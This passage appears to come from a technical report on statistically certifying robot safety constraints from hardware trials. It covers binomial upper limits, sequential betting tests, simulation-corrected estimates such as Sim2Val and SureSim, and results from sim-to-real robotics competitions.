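Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a violation. If each trial has a violation with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, researchers rule out any $p$ that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

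$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to $3/n$.

Five runs without a violation give an upper limit of 45 per cent on the violation rate, and ten give 26 per cent. SPiDR tested each policy in five runs on the car and ten on the Go1, so even a perfect record on the Go1 would have been consistent with a violation in one run out of four.

To show that $p$ is below a chosen value, the robot needs at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ clean trials, with $p$ set to that value. A chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$ needs 59 trials. Showing that $p$ is below 1 per cent takes 299, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Showing that a cart breaks its speed limit in fewer than one delivery in 10,000 would take 29,956 clean deliveries. No number of trials can confirm a hard constraint, which allows no violations.

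The table converts these counts into robot time, assuming that each reset takes one minute.

| Clean trials | Upper limit | Ten-second trials | Ten-second trials with resets | Five-minute trials | Five-minute trials with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 50 s | 6 min | 25 min | 30 min |
| 10 | 26% | 100 s | 12 min | 50 min | 1 h |
| 299 | just under 1% | 50 min | 5.8 h | 25 h | 30 h |
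| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 8.3 h | 58 h | 250 h | 300 h |

When trials last ten seconds, resets take up six sevenths of the total time, so automating the resets would help far more than it would with five-minute trials.

Short trials are cheaper but support a weaker claim, because a 1 per cent risk of a violation every ten seconds is much worse than the same risk every five minutes. If violations occur at a constant rate, $T$ hours without a violation give an upper limit of about $3/T$ violations per hour. The limit is 3.6 per hour after 299 ten-second trials and 0.12 per hour after 299 five-minute trials. By the same formula, the one-minute runs in which the H1 humanoid had no self-collisions rule out only rates above about three per minute.

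### Trials with some violations

If $k$ of the $n$ trials contain a violation, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05 .$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ violations or fewer. With $k=0$, the equation reduces to the one for a clean record. Statisticians call the result an exact binomial limit because it uses the binomial probabilities directly. The common shortcut of adding two standard errors to the observed rate fails for rare violations. After a clean record, for example, it gives an upper limit of zero no matter how few trials were run.

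Getting the upper limit on the violation rate below 1 per cent takes 473 trials if one contains a violation, and 628 if two do. Hsu and colleagues' quadruped collided in 4 of its 30 runs in real rooms, or 13 per cent. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on its collision rate would be 28 per cent.

A limit on expected cost is harder to confirm, because one very bad episode can change the average. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, review the standard formulas. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of possible costs. If an episode can have between 0 and 1,000 violating steps, then with 95 per cent confidence the measured average is within

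$$1000\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. Suppose the budget is 25 and the measured average is 20. Reducing the error to 5 steps takes about 74,000 trials. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the observed variation between episodes, but it would need more than 1,700 trials even if every episode had exactly the same cost. Both formulas have to allow for a rare episode in which the robot violates its constraint at every step.

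### What counts as an independent trial

Suppose an arm runs 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and breaks its speed limit on 200 steps, all in the same episode. Treating the 100,000 steps as independent gives a violation rate of 0.2 per cent per step, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.17 to 0.23 per cent. That interval is too narrow, because one event caused all 200 violations. The estimate should instead count episodes. One in 100 had a violation, which gives an upper limit of 4.7 per cent per episode.

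More generally, if the results of any two steps in a run have correlation $r$, then $m$ steps carry about as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $m = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.1$, that is about ten. A faster sensor would record more violations during the same stumble but would add almost no evidence about how often the robot stumbles.

Whole runs can be correlated too. Hsu and colleagues did 30 runs in only ten rooms. If a room's layout largely determines whether the robot collides, those runs are closer to ten independent trials. One run in each of 30 rooms would have been better evidence for a claim about new rooms.

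Varied conditions matter as much as the number of trials, because the upper limit applies only to the conditions from which the trials were randomly sampled. Suppose a tenth of a warehouse floor is wet, and a robot violates its constraint in 20 per cent of trials there and never on dry floor. Its overall violation rate is 2 per cent. An engineer who runs 299 trials on dry floor will see no violations and conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the engineer instead picks places at random across the whole floor, the chance of seeing no violations in 299 trials is about 0.2 per cent.

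Spreading trials across many conditions leaves few for each one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports 1,115 real runs, about 223 per policy, but only five for each combination of policy, task and type of change. If one policy had completed all of its runs without a violation, the upper limit on its violation rate would be 1.3 per cent for the whole mixture of conditions but 45 per cent for any single combination.

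Engineers who can run only a few trials may prefer to choose the most informative conditions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions within 100 real trials. Choosing conditions based on earlier results can reveal a policy's weak points sooner, but the binomial formulas no longer apply directly because they assume the conditions were chosen at random.

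### Comparing two controllers

To compare two controllers on hardware, researchers can run both from each starting condition, in random order so that warm motors or a low battery don't favour one of them. Pairs of runs in which both controllers violate the constraint, or neither does, don't show which is safer. If the controllers are equally safe, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either one.

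Suppose that in 20 paired trials, the old controller alone violates the constraint in seven pairs, and the new one alone never does. If the controllers were equally safe, the chance that all seven differing pairs would favour the same controller is $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or 1.6 per cent. Reaching the usual 5 per cent significance level takes at least six differing pairs, even when they all favour the same controller. If one controller violates its constraint in 2 per cent of trials and the other never does, getting six differing pairs requires running about 300 pairs on average.

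Small differences in success rates also take many trials to confirm. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm put a carrot on a plate, with 100 trials for each policy and setting. One policy succeeded in 68 per cent of trials under normal conditions and 59 per cent when distracting objects were more common. Another succeeded in 76 per cent under normal conditions. None of the statistical tests could confirm either difference from the first policy's 68 per cent. If the true success rates equalled the observed ones, confirming the differences would take a budget of about 500 trials.

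### Stopping early without inflating error

Researchers rarely know in advance how large a difference is, so they are tempted to check results as they arrive and stop when the difference looks convincing. As with Dejavu's tests of new policies, repeated checks make a false result more likely. An ordinary statistical test is therefore valid only if researchers check once, after a number of trials fixed beforehand.

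Extending a test after a violation has the same effect. Suppose a laboratory plans 299 clean trials but will extend the test to 473 trials if it sees one violation. That is the correct number for a test designed from the start to allow one violation, but the option to extend gives a robot that violates its constraint in exactly 1 per cent of trials a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. Allowing another extension, to 628 trials, after a second violation raises the chance to 9.3 per cent.

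Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets that the new controller is better:

1. Start with a wealth of $X_0 = 1$.
2. Choose a stake $\xi_n$ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
3. Run both controllers and give each a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better behaviour.
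4. Update the wealth: $X_n = X_{n-1}\big(1 + \xi_n (r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)$.
5. Conclude that the new controller is better if the wealth reaches 20.

If the new controller is no better, the wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 5 per cent, however often the researchers check the results. With a score of 1 for a clean trial, 0 for a violation and a stake of 0.5, a pair in which only the old controller fails multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so eight such pairs are enough to reach 20. A stake of 1 would need only five, but one pair in which only the new controller failed would reduce the wealth to zero permanently.

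STEP, a test that Snyder, Hancock and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires a preset maximum number of trials, each scored only as a success or failure. Before testing begins, it calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping after each trial, while keeping the total chance of a false positive within the chosen limit. On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of trials. STEP could have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum, instead of the 50 that the researchers ran. Across three simulated tasks, it needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than other sequential tests.

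Scoring partial progress can save more trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues replayed hardware results from five tasks that had taken 500 runs in fixed batches. STEP would have needed 376 runs using success and failure, and N-SCORE 286 using partial scores. An older betting method would have needed 260 with the same scores, so the saving on this hardware came from the scores, not from how N-SCORE chooses stakes.

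The smallest distance to an obstacle could also serve as the score, although a controller with a better average distance might still collide more often.

Comparing several policies creates more chances for error. Five policies form ten pairs, and the simplest correction allows each pair a tenth of the total error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) loosens this limit by passing the error allowance of each decided pair on to the undecided ones, much as Dejavu does with its tests. Researchers can use simulated results to choose which pairs start with the largest allowances, provided they fix the allowances before the hardware tests begin. A wrong simulated ranking then wastes trials but does not raise the chance of an incorrect final ranking. AnyRank needed up to 50 per cent fewer hardware trials than earlier methods with comparable guarantees.

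### Correcting a simulated average with hardware trials

Simulation can also contribute to the estimate itself. The idea is to run many simulated trials, then correct their average with the error measured on a few pairs of real and simulated trials. Let $F_i$ be the result of hardware trial $i$, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Let $G_i$ be the result of a simulated trial from the same starting conditions, and let $G'_1,\dots,G'_N$ be the results of $N$ further simulated trials. The corrected estimate is

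$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - G_i).$$

Suppose 3 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials contain a violation. In 100 pairs, the robot violates its constraint eight times and the simulated robot four times. The simulator was therefore too low by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 7 per cent. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large it is. Its precision depends on how much the difference varies from pair to pair:

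$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F-G)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{N}.$$

If real and simulated results have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the first term is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. When $\rho$ is below 0.5, this term exceeds $\sigma^2/n$, the variance from hardware trials alone, so adding the simulation makes the estimate less precise.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this by multiplying every simulated result by a coefficient $\beta$. The best choice is $\frac{N}{N+n}\operatorname{Cov}(F,G)/\operatorname{Var}(G)$, which gives

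$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With unlimited simulation, the factor in brackets falls to $1-\rho^2$. For $\rho = 0.9$, this reduces the variance to 19 per cent, so 100 paired trials are as precise as 526 hardware trials alone. For $\rho = 0.5$, they are only as precise as 133. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results across individual trials of one policy. Correlations between simulated and real leaderboards are calculated across the averages of different policies, so a simulator with a high leaderboard correlation may still have a low $\rho$.

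*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, SureSim, which fixes $\beta$ at 1 and gives intervals that are valid even with few trials. The paper tests it on a Franka Panda arm moving toy kitchen items. The table combines these results with those of Sim2Val.

| Test | Correlation $\rho$ | Pairs | Gain over hardware alone |
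|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val, car's distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 138 | 83% lower variance |
| SureSim, policy trained on one object | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% of hardware trials saved |
| SureSim, π0 with four object positions | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% of hardware trials saved |
| Sim2Val, quadruped's speed error | 0.07 | 200 | 0.3% lower variance |
| SureSim, π0 with three object positions | −0.05 | 60 | None |

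In the driving test, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real samples alone. Most of the remaining variance came from having only 781 extra simulated samples. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real results would reduce the variance to about 1 per cent of its value without simulation.

SureSim's savings are smaller than $1-\rho^2$ suggests. At $\rho = 0.72$, the formula would allow a saving of about half. Part of the difference comes from using intervals that hold for small samples. Badithela and colleagues also tested Sim2Val's intervals and found that these could miss the true average too often, especially as the amount of simulation grew.

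For the quadruped, Luo and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only 6 per cent. *Sim2Val* equates this improvement with 38 per cent more real tests. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, a 6 per cent reduction is equivalent to adding about 13 trials to the original 200. The 38 per cent figure appears to leave out the pairs used to train the model.

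Two methods from 2026 do not need pairs, which are hard to produce when nobody can measure exactly where the objects were. X4Val, by Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), trains a network to predict a trial's result from its starting conditions. For a block-stacking arm, they used 5,000 simulated runs, 100 real runs and 200 photographs of real starting positions from which the robot never ran. This gave a more precise estimate than the 100 real runs alone. The largest reduction in variance, 38 per cent, came from a driving test that used a detailed simulation in place of the real car.

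Chen and Weng use simulators to choose the stakes in a betting test, but only real results change the wealth, so their intervals are valid even if every simulator is wrong. Across tests that included a G1 humanoid following speed commands and a Go2 quadruped struck by a pendulum, the intervals were 52 per cent narrower than the average of nine other methods. With ten trials or fewer, they were only 10 per cent narrower.

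### Why rare violations gain less

If violations are rare and a simulator reproduces a fraction $c$ of the real ones without producing any false ones, $\rho^2$ is approximately $c$. A simulator that reproduces half of the real violations can therefore at best halve the variance. If half of its simulated violations are also false alarms, $\rho$ is about 0.5 and the variance falls by only a quarter. If the simulator does not model the cause of the violations, as the H1's simulator apparently did not for joint-speed violations, the simulated rate is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the hardware trials.

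A small sample can hide this weakness. Suppose 100 paired trials contain no violation in simulation or on hardware, while 10,000 further simulated trials contain five. Every difference within the pairs is zero, so the corrected estimate is 0.05 per cent, and the usual standard-error formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09 per cent. But the pairs provide no evidence about whether the simulator predicts violations, because none occurred, and the 100 hardware trials alone are consistent with a violation rate of almost 3 per cent.

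More careful methods have the same limit. In Chen and Weng's test, the largest permitted stake against a violation rate of 1 per cent multiplies the wealth by $1/0.99$ after each clean trial. The wealth reaches 20 after 299 trials, the same number as without a simulator. Any method needs at least that many clean trials to reliably certify a rate below 1 per cent if its guarantee must hold however wrong the simulator is. Certifying the rate with fewer trials requires an assumption about the simulator's accuracy. Sim2Val and X4Val estimate averages, and both papers leave methods for rare, severe outcomes to future work.

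Simulation can still save trials by finding the conditions that need testing. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates small failure probabilities with importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. Suppose simulation shows that a delivery cart is at risk only on steep ramps, which make up 2 per cent of its deliveries. Fifty-nine clean hardware trials on ramps would bound the violation rate there at 5 per cent, so ramps would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Confirming an overall rate of at most 0.1 per cent with randomly chosen deliveries would take 2,995 clean trials. The saving depends on the simulator being right about the other 98 per cent of deliveries, which the ramp trials do not test.

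## Competitions that tested controllers in simulation and on robots

Laboratories usually run hardware trials on their own controllers, so their results are hard to compare. In a competition, one group provides the robot and many teams submit controllers for the same task under the same limits. Several competitions have also scored the controllers in simulation, so their results help show whether controllers that respect limits in a simulator also do so on a robot.

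In most of these competitions, teams develop a controller in a simulator that the organisers provide, and the few teams with the best simulated scores then move to the robot. Because teams can tune a controller to a simulator they can run themselves, organisers keep part of the simulated test secret. They hold back some obstacle courses, or alter the simulator by adding noise, disturbances and errors in the robot's model. The AI Driving Olympics used similar stages as early as 2018. According to *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (2023), its organisers evaluated entries in simulation, then on standardised hardware, and finally at the conference.

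The entrance test saves robot time and keeps the worst controllers off the robot. It also narrows the evidence, because it excludes controllers that do badly in simulation but would have worked on the robot.

### A drone course with five levels

Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe a contest at the 2022 IROS robotics conference. Controllers had to fly a Crazyflie, a very small four-rotor drone, through a series of gates without touching anything or leaving the flight area. They received a gate's exact position only when the drone was within half a metre of it. The five scenarios added uncertainty step by step:

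- **Level 0:** the controller has perfect knowledge of the drone and the course.
- **Level 1:** the drone's mass and inertia vary.
- **Level 2:** the positions of gates and obstacles vary too.
- **Level 3:** all of these also change from one episode to the next.
- **Final:** a real drone flies a course with shifted gates and obstacles.

A flight with even one collision or constraint violation did not count as complete, and faster complete flights ranked higher. The judges applied this hard constraint only to the last episode of each level. One finalist, Ekuflie, ran its controller 100 times at level 3 and saw collisions in 2 per cent of runs and other violations in 4 per cent. If these were different runs, a single judged episode had a 94 per cent chance of containing neither, so the judging provided little evidence about the violation rate.

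The three finalists earned these points for safety and speed. The last column adds the points for using little flight and learning time.

| Team | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Real drone | Safety and speed | All points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekuflie | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 65 | 115 |
| USTC | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 85 |
| H² | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 150 |

H² won the competition because of its efficiency points. It had the fewest points of the three on safety and speed, although it did best on the real drone. Ekuflie led the two hardest simulated levels but came last of the three on the real drone.

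#### A simulator that waited for slow controllers

Ekuflie's controller solved an optimisation problem before each command. The simulator waited for the answer, and its software warned about slow controllers but did not cut them off. The real drone was supposed to receive 30 commands per second. According to Teetaert and colleagues, the controller could not keep up and fell back on flying more cautiously. Its real flights took about 21 seconds, compared with 10 to 11.5 seconds in the team's own simulations of level 3. The team suspects that radio delays also contributed.

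When a team's controller missed its deadlines, the fallback controller took over and the drone lost time. Without the fallback, the delays might have caused a crash. The organisers planned to enforce a strict time limit in later simulations, which would let teams discover the problem before running their controllers on a drone.

#### How closely the flights matched

In other respects, the simulator matched the hardware unusually closely. It ran the drone's own firmware, so teams could move their code to the hardware unchanged. To check the simulator's accuracy, the organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each, and the real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 cm on average.

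The finalists' simulated and real flights, ten of each per team, did not match as closely. Even the smallest root-mean-square error, Ekuflie's, was about 20 cm in each horizontal direction and 7 cm in height. Part of the increase may come from comparing positions at the same moment, because a drone that flies the right path late gets a large error without coming any closer to a gatepost. USTC's drone, for example, ended up a few seconds behind its simulated counterpart.

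Teetaert and colleagues conclude that safety transferred well for all three teams. The real paths in their plots have the same shape as the simulated ones, which supports this conclusion. But they do not report how many of the 30 real flights contained a collision. An average path error cannot replace that count, because a drone may clip a gate when its error is largest.

### Air hockey in an altered simulator

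The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held with the NeurIPS 2023 machine-learning conference, relied much more on an altered simulator. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) describe the competition in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*. Teams could train freely in an ideal simulation of a KUKA arm and its table. The organisers then evaluated each controller in a second version with measurement noise, lost tracking, puck disturbances and errors in the arm model. To imitate limited access to a robot, they let teams use this version once a day and download the recordings.

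The qualifying round had three tasks: scoring a goal, stopping an incoming puck and moving the puck into a good position. Each controller attempted each task 1,000 times, or 2.8 hours of play per task. In every episode, it collected penalty points for the kinds of violation that occurred:

- 3 points if the mallet left the table area or moved more than 2 cm above or below its playing height
- 2 points if a joint exceeded its position limit
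- 1 point if a joint exceeded its speed limit
- 0.5 to 2 points if computing a command took longer than 20 ms

Controllers with at most 500 points per task counted as "deployable" and ranked above all others. The threshold was generous enough that a controller would still pass if it broke a joint-speed limit in every second episode but did nothing else wrong.

Penalties changed the ranking. The team RL3_polimi had the third-highest task score but collected 920 penalty points when hitting the puck. Eight entries ranked above it, including one that had no penalties but never scored a goal. In the tournament that followed, Air-HocKIT outscored an opponent 57–2 but lost the match because it had 238.5 penalty points to the opponent's 40.

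The champion, AiRLIHockey, won all 11 of its tournament matches but collected between 54 and 78 penalty points in each, above the organisers' limit of 45 per match for a deployable controller.

#### Which alterations mattered

The organisers also tested the controllers by changing one condition at a time. Success fell most when tracking was lost, which froze the puck's reported position, and when disturbances affected the puck's motion. Errors in the arm model had little effect because the arm's low-level controller kept correcting its position. Measurement noise also had little effect, since most teams filtered it out.

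This ablation measured task success, not violations, and the two may respond differently. Air-HocKIT found that the arm's movements in the altered simulator differed by up to 1 cm from those in its training simulator. A difference of 1 cm rarely decides whether a shot scores, but it is half of the 2 cm by which the mallet is allowed to rise or sink. An error in the arm model could therefore barely affect the score and still be a main cause of penalties.

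#### On the real table

The top three teams then moved to the real arms, where about 40 ms passed between observing the puck and acting on it. The controllers had not been trained with this delay, and movements that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe.

The organisers therefore added a safety layer that checked each command before the arm carried it out. The layer kept the mallet level with the table and checked that the arm could reach the requested speed and acceleration. If the mallet flipped over, the layer lifted it and returned the arm to its starting position. The organisers paused the game for rarer dangers. They also fitted the arm with a sprung rod and a foam-cored mallet, and tuned the controllers by hand.

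Every team performed considerably worse on hardware than in simulation. The organisers based the final ranking on simulation alone because the hardware stage had needed so much of their help. This was fair to the teams, but it means the official ranking does not reflect how well the controllers worked on hardware.

#### Does the altered simulator predict real results?

Liu, Günster and colleagues nevertheless write that their altered simulator closely predicts what to expect on the real robot. They recorded two full games, which are weak evidence for such a broad claim and too few to cover all three pairings of the three teams. They describe several goals in each game, some false score detections and flipped mallets, but do not compare scores or violations with the simulated matches. The organisers do report that the approach that won in simulation was also the best on the robot, though with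 three teams a random guess would pick the right winner a third of the time.

The claim may be right about the order of the teams, but it conflicts with the large drop in performance if it is about how well each team would play. It is almost impossible to test for penalties, because the safety layer changed commands that might otherwise have broken a limit.

Jankowski, Marić and colleagues (2024), a group that included the AiRLIHockey team and some of the organisers, collected better data in a later experiment. In *Distilling Contact Planning for Fast Trajectory Optimization in Robot Air Hockey*, they took 100 shots with each of five controllers in simulation and on the real table. Three controllers were versions of the team's own method. The others were a conventional planner and ATACOM, the safe-learning method from the day-long air hockey experiment.

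| Controller | Goals in simulation | Goals on the real table |
|---|---|---|
| Team's method, tuned for accuracy | 93% | 78% |
| ATACOM | 90% | 13% |
| Team's method, balanced | 80% | 60% |
| Team's method, tuned for puck speed | 61% | 31% |
| Conventional planner | 51% | 49% |

The rank correlation is only 0.30, mainly because of ATACOM, which ran on the real table without retraining. Excluding ATACOM raises the correlation to 0.80. The planner kept nearly all its accuracy, but its settings had come from the real system.

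This simulation may not have included the competition's alterations. In the qualifying round, which did include them, ATACOM scored on 18 per cent of its attempts. That is much closer to its 13 per cent on the real table than the 90 per cent in the later simulation, which suggests that the alterations helped. But the planner scored on only 13 per cent of its attempts in the altered simulator and 49 per cent on the real table, so the altered simulator ranked the two controllers in the wrong order. The qualifying task was also harder, with a moving opponent and a minimum puck speed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. These results suggest that altering the simulator revealed a fragile controller but did not reliably rank controllers.

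### A robustness score and a real pendulum

Another competition explicitly scored controllers on how they performed in altered simulators. Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, report on the AI Olympics at IROS 2024, where controllers had to swing up a two-link pendulum and balance it upright by driving only one joint. The machine is called an acrobot when the motor is at the elbow and a pendubot when it is at the shoulder.

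The robustness score was the share of successful swing-ups in simulations with wrong model parameters, noisy speed measurements, noisy torque, slow motors, delays or random pushes. The organisers increased most of these in 21 steps. In the final, each controller had ten trials on the real pendulum, with no advance information about the pushes.

| Controller | Acrobot: robustness in simulation | Acrobot: real successes | Pendubot: robustness in simulation | Pendubot: real successes |
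|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 |

On the acrobot, the controller with the lowest robustness score succeeded in all ten trials, and the one with the highest score succeeded in one. Ten trials per controller are enough to establish a difference that large, but too few to separate the top two. If two failures fall at random among the top two controllers' 20 trials, both belong to the same controller 47 per cent of the time.

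Robustness in simulation may still be useful despite the reversal. MC-PILCO learns a model of the machine from data, and its team trained it on recordings from the real pendulum before the final, so the winning policy was not the one scored in simulation. EvolSAC's team could not travel to the conference and did not adjust its controller to the machine there. The results compare what each team achieved with the hardware access it had. They do not measure how well a fixed policy transfers, but they do suggest that a modest amount of real data can matter more than a high score across many altered simulators.

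The scoring rewarded fast, smooth and efficient swing-ups and did not count constraint violations, so the reversal concerns task success.

### Collisions that count on both testbeds

In the BARN Challenge, a race for wheeled robots, a collision counts as a failure both in simulation and on hardware. In the 2024 edition (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*), controllers first drove through 50 hidden simulated courses, ten times each. Four teams then drove a real Jackal robot through three cardboard-box courses that left it a few centimetres of clearance, with five timed trials on each.

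A successful simulated trial earned at most 0.5 points, and a failed one earned nothing. A team's success rate was therefore at least its average score divided by 0.5.

| Team | Simulated score | Simulated success, at least | Official real result | All timed real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiCS-KI | 0.476 | 95% | 6 of 9 | 10 of 15 |
| AIMS | 0.472 | 94% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 15 |
| EIT-NUS | 0.380 | 76% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 15 |
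| MLDA_EEE | 0.248 | 50% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 15 |

The official result counted only the best three of the five trials on each course. This is reasonable in a race, but it leaves out failures. MLDA_EEE failed two of its five trials on the first course, but only its three successes counted. Over all three courses, its success rate is 56 per cent by the official count and 33 per cent over all trials. Safety evidence drawn from competition results needs the rate over all trials.

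The drop from simulation to hardware had several causes. The organisers had deliberately made the real courses harder than the year before, so the simulator does not account for all of it. AIMS probably had a bug caused by a mismatch in sensor dimensions. LiCS-KI added a safety layer for the real courses that it had not used in simulation, then failed all five trials on the hardest course.

Participation is also small and varies from year to year. Ten teams entered the simulated round in 2023 and six reached the robot, according to that year's report, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023). In 2024, six teams entered the simulated round and four reached the robot. Results from so few teams can still be informative. For example, one team did well in simulation and then failed 15 times out of 15 on the robot.

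### Remote access to shared robots

Most research groups do not own the robot they would like to test on. *Real Robot Challenge* (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2021) describes eight identical platforms that teams can use remotely. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems hosts the platforms, each with three robotic fingers that can push, grip and lift objects. A team submits code over the internet, and the system runs it on a randomly chosen platform and returns all the recorded data.

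In the competitions of 2020 and 2021, teams had to solve a task in simulation before they could use the robots. Seven teams qualified in 2020 and used about 250 hours of robot time. For the final evaluation, the organisers ran every team's code on several robots with the same set of goals, so that no team could benefit from an easy goal or an unusually good robot.

Hardware and software safety checks let teams run unpredictable learning algorithms without supervision, with almost no failures over hundreds of hours. This is good evidence that the checks can protect the platform, but much weaker evidence that the controllers were safe. The ranking used only reward, which measured how close the object was to its goal, so relying on the safety checks did not directly lower a controller's score.

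In 2021, the winning policy, which was trained with reinforcement learning, moved fast and recovered quickly but dropped the cube more often than the runner-up, which held it securely and moved slowly. The ranking might well have been reversed if the scoring had treated a dropped cube as a constraint violation.

Good performance on a real robot can also fail to carry over to a different object. In 2020 the team in second place with a 65 mm cube fell to sixth when the organisers replaced the cube with a small elongated block. The robots were the same, and the only other difference was a few weeks of development.

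#### Limits and lost time in 2025

*3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025), the competition page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), sets limits on torque, speed and joint position. If a controller exceeds a limit on the real pendulum, the system usually switches the controller off and brings the pendulum to rest. The score is the time spent upright during a 60-second run, so a violation lowers the score only through the time lost to the shutdown. A brief violation near the end of a run would lower it very little.

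The rules also mean that passing in simulation does not show that a controller is safe on the real robot. The general task rules allow joint speeds up to 30 rad/s, but the protocol for the real robot allows only 20 rad/s. A controller that peaks at 25 rad/s would meet the general limit but trigger a shutdown on the robot, even if the simulator were perfect. The real pendulum also had different physical parameters from the simulated one, and the organisers published them so that teams could retrain.

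#### What sharing a robot solves

Shared hardware gives every team access to a robot and makes comparisons fairer. Each team at the 2025 AI Olympics had 15 hours of remote time on the pendulum, with a video link and an organiser to help. Every controller ran on the same motors and sensors, under the same limits. Comparisons are rarely this fair when a single laboratory tests its new method against its own version of a rival's.

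Equal access does not guarantee equal preparation, as EvolSAC's absence from the 2024 final showed. It also leaves much of the safety engineering to the organisers. When they supply the safety layer, tune the controllers and decide when to pause, the hardware result reflects the whole system, not just the team's controller. A team that moves its controller to another robot loses that protection. Organisers should at least log every command the safety layer changes and every human intervention, and publish the counts for each team.

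Competition organisers could run enough trials more easily than most laboratories. DFKI reserved the last of each team's 15 hours for the final test. Even if 60 clean one-minute runs filled that hour, they would only bound the violation rate at 4.9 per cent per run. A bound of 1 per cent needs 299 clean trials. With the two-minute episodes of the Real Robot Challenge, these would take about ten hours on one platform but only 75 minutes on eight, not counting resets. The organisers could have tested all seven finalists of 2020 this way in less than nine hours, a small addition to the 250 hours that the finalists spent on development.

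## Judging a hardware demonstration by its research content

A laboratory that demonstrates its own method on hardware chooses the task, the limits, the scoring and which runs to show, so an impressive demonstration can still provide little evidence about the method. In a competition, the organisers set the task, limits and scoring in advance.

A reader can start by asking which claim the researchers would have given up if the robot had failed. Suppose a laboratory films a cart delivering boxes, with a safety filter meant to keep it below 1 m/s. If the cart had gone too fast, the researchers might have concluded that the filter does not work on real carts, or they might have blamed a loose wheel, tightened it and filmed again. If they would have explained away any failure like this, the film they published is only weak evidence that the filter works.

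A loose wheel may be to blame. Running the cart both with and without the filter, on the same wheels and in the same session, helps to settle the question, because a loose wheel is unlikely to explain a large difference between the two runs.

The 2027 *Call for Papers* for Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading conference, now has reviewers judge a paper's hypothesis and method before the experiments are finished. It also rules out rejecting a paper for negative results.

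### How far a video should move a belief

Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent sure that a safety method transfers from simulation to a robot. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule for updating this belief is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the method transfers})}{P(\text{evidence if it does not})} .$$

Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident that a method transfers, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the laboratory could produce a good video in 95 per cent of cases where the method transfers and in 60 per cent of cases where it doesn't, seeing the video raises the odds to $4 \times 0.95/0.60 = 6.3$, or 86 per cent confidence. Suppose the laboratory instead runs a test with a fixed protocol, which 90 per cent of methods that transfer would pass and only 10 per cent of the others would. A pass raises the odds to $4 \times 0.90/0.10 = 36$, or 97 per cent confidence.

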